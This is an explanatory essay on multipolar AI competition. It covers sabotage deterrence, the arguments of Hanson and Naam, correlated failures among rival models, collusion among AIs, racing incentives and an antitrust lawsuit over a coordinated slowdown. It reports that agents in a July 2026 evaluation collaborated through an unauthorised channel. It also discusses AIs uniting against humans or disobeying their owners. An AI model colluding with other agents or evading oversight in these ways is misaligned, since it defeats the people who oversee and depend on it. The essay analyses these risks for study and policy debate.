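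His other objections are harder to answer. Each side would have to believe that superintelligence was close, that the other side believed it too, and that an attempt to build it would provoke an attack. He notes that countries have seldom launched preventive strikes, even when they made strategic sense, and that nobody stopped North Korea from building a nuclear bomb. He also expects sabotage by human agents to become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors.

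The threat also needs a clear point at which an attack becomes justified. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable red line, with AI, where progress is gradual and partly hidden. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss the advance that mattered, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack unnecessarily. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the models but weak enough to let rival states watch and damage the projects.

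If security became too strong for sabotage to work, states could threaten only missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman think a state might still risk a limited strike, betting that its rival would not respond with nuclear weapons. The state would have to strike before its rival's AI was finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, answers some of the critics. They say that spies and military hackers need little excuse to watch rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, because that is already their job. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. They reject the charge that threats of sabotage are coercive, calling them self-defence because a bid to dominate everyone else with superintelligence can itself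 be an act of war. Their first point is a good reason to think some sabotage is likely, but it is weaker evidence that sabotage would deter anyone, because secret preparations can deter a rival only if the rival knows about them.

Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes a first strike attractive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, consider the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage dangerous in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry robust enough to withstand attacks, so that a rival gains less by attacking it.

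Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to disarm it might attack. Fear of a decisive advantage could therefore cause a war between great powers even if competition would have kept every lead small.

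## Would many rival AIs keep people safe?

If no developer pulls far ahead, several rivals will own AI systems of similar power. Hanson and Naam both expect this, and each has argued that people could live safely in such a world. Their critics reply that many evenly matched AIs could harm people as badly as a single dominant one.

### The cost of imperfect control

Hanson begins with today's organisations, where managers and officials take some of the money and power that should go to owners, customers or citizens. Economists call these gains rents, and Hanson treats their size as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations. He argues that competition keeps rents tolerable, even though a large company is in effect far more intelligent than any one person.

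AI managers might be harder to control, because they would be faster and more competent than people and would share less of their culture. Hanson thinks that even if managers' rents doubled or quadrupled, people would still have a rich and growing future. If managers take 5 per cent of an organisation's income in rents today and AI managers took 20 per cent, everyone else's share would fall from 95 to 80 per cent. If the economy doubled every three months, growth would make up the difference in about three weeks. But this assumes that the AIs' share stays limited. Hanson's critics fear that AIs would take everything once nobody could stop them, and growth could not make up for that.

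In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson considers what would happen if an AI stopped obeying its owner. A taxi company would soon notice that its scheduling AI had stopped sending cars to passengers, and would replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do substantial damage before investors or the government cut off its supplies. But Hanson sees this as a kind of coup. He thinks organisations already know how to guard against coups, and that coups threaten outsiders very little. Where outsiders could get hurt, as with cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations, he would rely on liability insurance.

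An invented example shows why he finds small ventures reassuring. If 1,000 equal-sized ventures made up the whole economy and each had a 1 per cent chance of being taken over each year, about ten would be taken over in a typical year. The world would lose control of 1 per cent of its economy, and the other 990 ventures could help contain the damage.

However, a venture's share of the economy is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A captured laboratory that released an engineered virus might account for a thousandth of the economy and still kill millions elsewhere. Insurance would not help much, since no insurer could pay for a loss on that scale. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for fraud, theft and bad management, and weakest for AI systems that can make or use weapons.

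### Rivals as a check on one another

Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future with powerful AI. In the first, the most trustworthy people build a single superintelligence before anyone else and design it to be safe. In the second, which he calls the plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and this makes society more resilient. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world and compares it to democracy, which is also messy and imperfect. But he blames some of the worst catastrophes of the last century on concentrated power, so he thinks anyone who prefers the first vision needs extremely strong evidence.

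The main practical benefit of having several AIs is that people can use one against another. Hanson expects people to have AI advisers when they deal with AI competitors, and one company's model can search for hidden flaws in another's. Having several developers also allows more than one attempt at building a safe AI. If one company builds an AI with dangerous aims and the others can contain it, they can learn from the mistake and build a better one.

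The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) adds that rivals can stop a leader from dominating the world without being able to dominate it themselves, because they only need technology that can counter the leader's, which usually takes less time to develop. This is often true of conquest, where the defender has prepared positions and local support, but less true of a pandemic, where designing one virus may be quicker than making and distributing a vaccine for everyone.

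A reader of Naam's post doubted that diversity is good in itself, and asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is unfair, since AI does far more useful work than weapons do, but it shows that Naam's argument holds only if widely available AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The many software repairs that followed Anthropic's limited release of Mythos are encouraging, though in that case defenders got the tool before attackers did.

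### Rivals with the same flaw

These checks work much less well if the rival systems tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a company has three AIs review some computer code for sabotage, and each misses one attempt in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same attempt only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in 1,000 attempts. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share. They will then all miss about one attempt in 20. Each reviewer is as good as before, but the three together are 50 times worse.

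The same problem affects Hanson's argument about small ventures. If all 1,000 ventures ran on one model and a flaw in that model caused the takeovers, the average yearly loss could still be 1 per cent of the economy. But that average would reflect a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything at once, with no unaffected ventures left to help.

Nearly all rival models use the transformer design, their developers train them on much of the same public text, and some developers buy practice tasks from the same suppliers. Distillation adds to the similarity, because a student model learns its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. The leaks and imitation that keep leads short therefore also make rival systems more alike. If every developer copied the leader within weeks, the AIs would be nearly equal, but they would have little of the variety that makes a second opinion useful.

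The leading models still differ somewhat in their strengths, as their results on mathematics and software engineering show, and in the rules companies choose for how they should behave. Developers could find out how much this variety helps keep people safe by running the same safety tests on one another's models and counting how often the models fail on the same cases.

### Would the AIs side with one another?

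Rival AIs could also cooperate against people despite having quite different aims. Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would end up cooperating with one another but not with humanity. He thinks people could not join their agreements, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. An AI might be able to check that another AI would keep a promise by inspecting its code, but people would have no similar way to prove that they would keep theirs.

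Kokotajlo supports this view with an analogy from colonial history. European powers fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them without much fighting over the division. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, for example, 14 states agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. In 1900, troops from eight rival powers marched together on Beijing. People in a country that these powers wanted could not count on the rivalry between them for protection.

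He also asks which alliances would be stable. A group of AIs might ally with people against one dangerous AI and win. The members would have to decide whom to push out next, and people would be the obvious choice because they would be falling further behind and contributing less each year.

The first of Hanson's two replies is that people make AIs and bring them into human society, where each one starts out working for a particular person or organisation. Nothing like this happened with the colonial powers, or when people came to dominate horses, another comparison Kokotajlo had used. Hanson can believe that AIs will become powerful, but sees no reason for them to naturally unite against the people they work for.

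Kokotajlo answered with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis. Its cliffs make it impossible to invade, so Europeans can come only as traders, servants and craftsmen. But the islanders' religion forbids them to learn how any European technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to one and run nearly the whole economy, including the research. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would lose power long before then, even though every European had arrived to serve them. The ban represents people's inability to keep up with AI, so the story is persuasive only to someone who already expects people to be unable to understand or contribute to the most advanced work.

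Hanson's second reply is that shared laws would protect the weaker party too. AIs with different owners and aims would need property rights, contracts and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing people would weaken those protections. In *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), Hanson describes the most likely future as "lawful capitalism", with law and competition both pushing companies to make their AIs behave well. Similar laws already protect retired people in rich countries. Most could not defend their savings by force, but younger people rarely consider seizing those savings because the same laws protect their own.

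Colonial rule shows how this protection can fail. Colonial powers usually had one set of legal rights for Europeans and another for the people they ruled, so a government could take African land without making property owners in Paris or London feel less secure. AIs could set up separate rights for themselves and people at least as easily. The protection would be stronger if people and AIs depended on the same courts, registers and contracts, because nobody could then cancel one group's rights without disrupting the other's.

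There is already some evidence that AI agents can cooperate without permission. During an evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate computer environments used an unauthorised channel to work together, according to the METR and Redwood Research investigation that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Because the agents all came from one developer and faced similar tasks, the incident is good evidence that copies of related models can join forces, but much weaker evidence that models from competing companies can. It also undermines any plan that counts a thousand copies of one model as a thousand independent checks.

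### Competition rewards speed

Competition can also make each developer less careful. Suppose two developers share profits worth 100. If they work at the same pace, they get 50 each. If only one hurries, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Each developer that hurries also adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost both of them 100. On average, a developer can expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
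|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 |
| Developer hurries | 70 | 30 |

Each developer earns 20 more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 30 instead of 50. These figures also exclude the harm to everyone else. Hurrying would be less profitable than taking care only if an accident cost the developer more than 300, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 300 would cancel the extra 30 in profit. Liability can raise the developer's cost from an accident, which supports Hanson's remedy, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

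The developers' own employees describe something similar. In a July 2026 statement, senior staff from several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The pressure has limits, since Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale and OpenAI delayed Astra while rivals were close behind. But those companies only delayed selling a finished model for weeks or months, which harms a company much less than falling behind in research.

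Over a longer period, competition might also favour AIs that spend little on people. Suppose two groups of AI-run companies start at the same size. If one reinvests everything and doubles each year, while the other gives part of its income to people and grows by 90 per cent a year, the first will be nearly three times as large after 20 years and 13 times as large after 50. This could happen without any AI attacking anyone. A tax on both groups would remove the difference, but only if governments could still collect it.

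### The dispute over slowing down together

Developers that would fall too far behind if they slowed down alone might slow down together, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) examined this problem after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down in favour of stronger safety measures. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" from competition law for certain safety conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day, and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Two days later, Altman said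 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies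 knew the legal risk.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to private companies replacing "individual accountability" with a collective decision. This worry is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would also save the leaders money and protect them from one another. But the staff statement described individual restraint as too costly, so the plaintiffs' preferred solution depends on companies resisting competitive pressure or on governments acting.

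American officials have shown little sympathy for the companies. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an exemption at once. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which was more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that it thought the companies wanted protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

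Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance from regulators. One suggested that the Justice Department answer companies' requests for business review letters, which state whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Another noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would endanger the public. The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves several routes for joint safety work.

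Even a lawful agreement among the four companies would leave out developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the leaders halved their pace to 7.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a Chinese developer eight months behind, or about ten points, would catch up in 16 months if it kept gaining 15 points a year. It might take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' advances and would have fewer to copy. But the leaders would see the gap closing and be tempted to abandon the agreement. Having many capable rivals makes domination by one company less likely, but it also makes a joint slowdown harder to arrange and keep.

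Hanson would not regret this. He fears that slowing AI could end up stopping it, as he believes fear-driven regulation stopped nuclear power. He also thinks people will learn to control AI mainly by handling real systems. That argument is good if early failures are small enough to learn from, which again depends on whether ventures fail one at a time.

### What a balance prevents and what it leaves open

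A balance between rivals prevents any one actor from imposing its will on everyone, for as long as the balance lasts. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, lists several dangers that this would avoid or reduce. A single organisation in control of AI could lock in its own values permanently, attract ruthless people who wanted to run it, and expose the world to its mistakes. Rival powers would also have reason to attack it before it gained control. These dangers are serious, and Naam is right to count avoiding them as a large benefit of having many rival AIs.

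A balance of power between rival AIs could protect people only while it lasted. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the chance of a breakdown within 30 years would be 26 per cent. A balance between companies also does not stop a government from seizing all of them, and a balance between states does not stop a ruler from using AI against his own citizens.

The same essay accepts that a multipolar world could put dangerous tools into many more hands. If each holder of some AI capability had a one in 1,000 chance of using it to cause a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.5 per cent with five holders and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. Competition tends to increase the number of holders, because it lowers prices and encourages some developers to publish their models' weights. Safeguards and better defences could reduce the chance for each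 holder, but they would have to reduce it a thousandfold to offset a thousandfold increase in holders.

Furman expects the market to remain competitive, but cautions that neither competition nor monopoly guards against rapid dislocation. If AI took over a large share of office work within two years, the workers would lose their jobs whether one company sold the AI or ten did. Ten companies would probably sell it more cheaply, so customers would gain more, but employers might also adopt it sooner, leaving governments less time to help the people it replaced.
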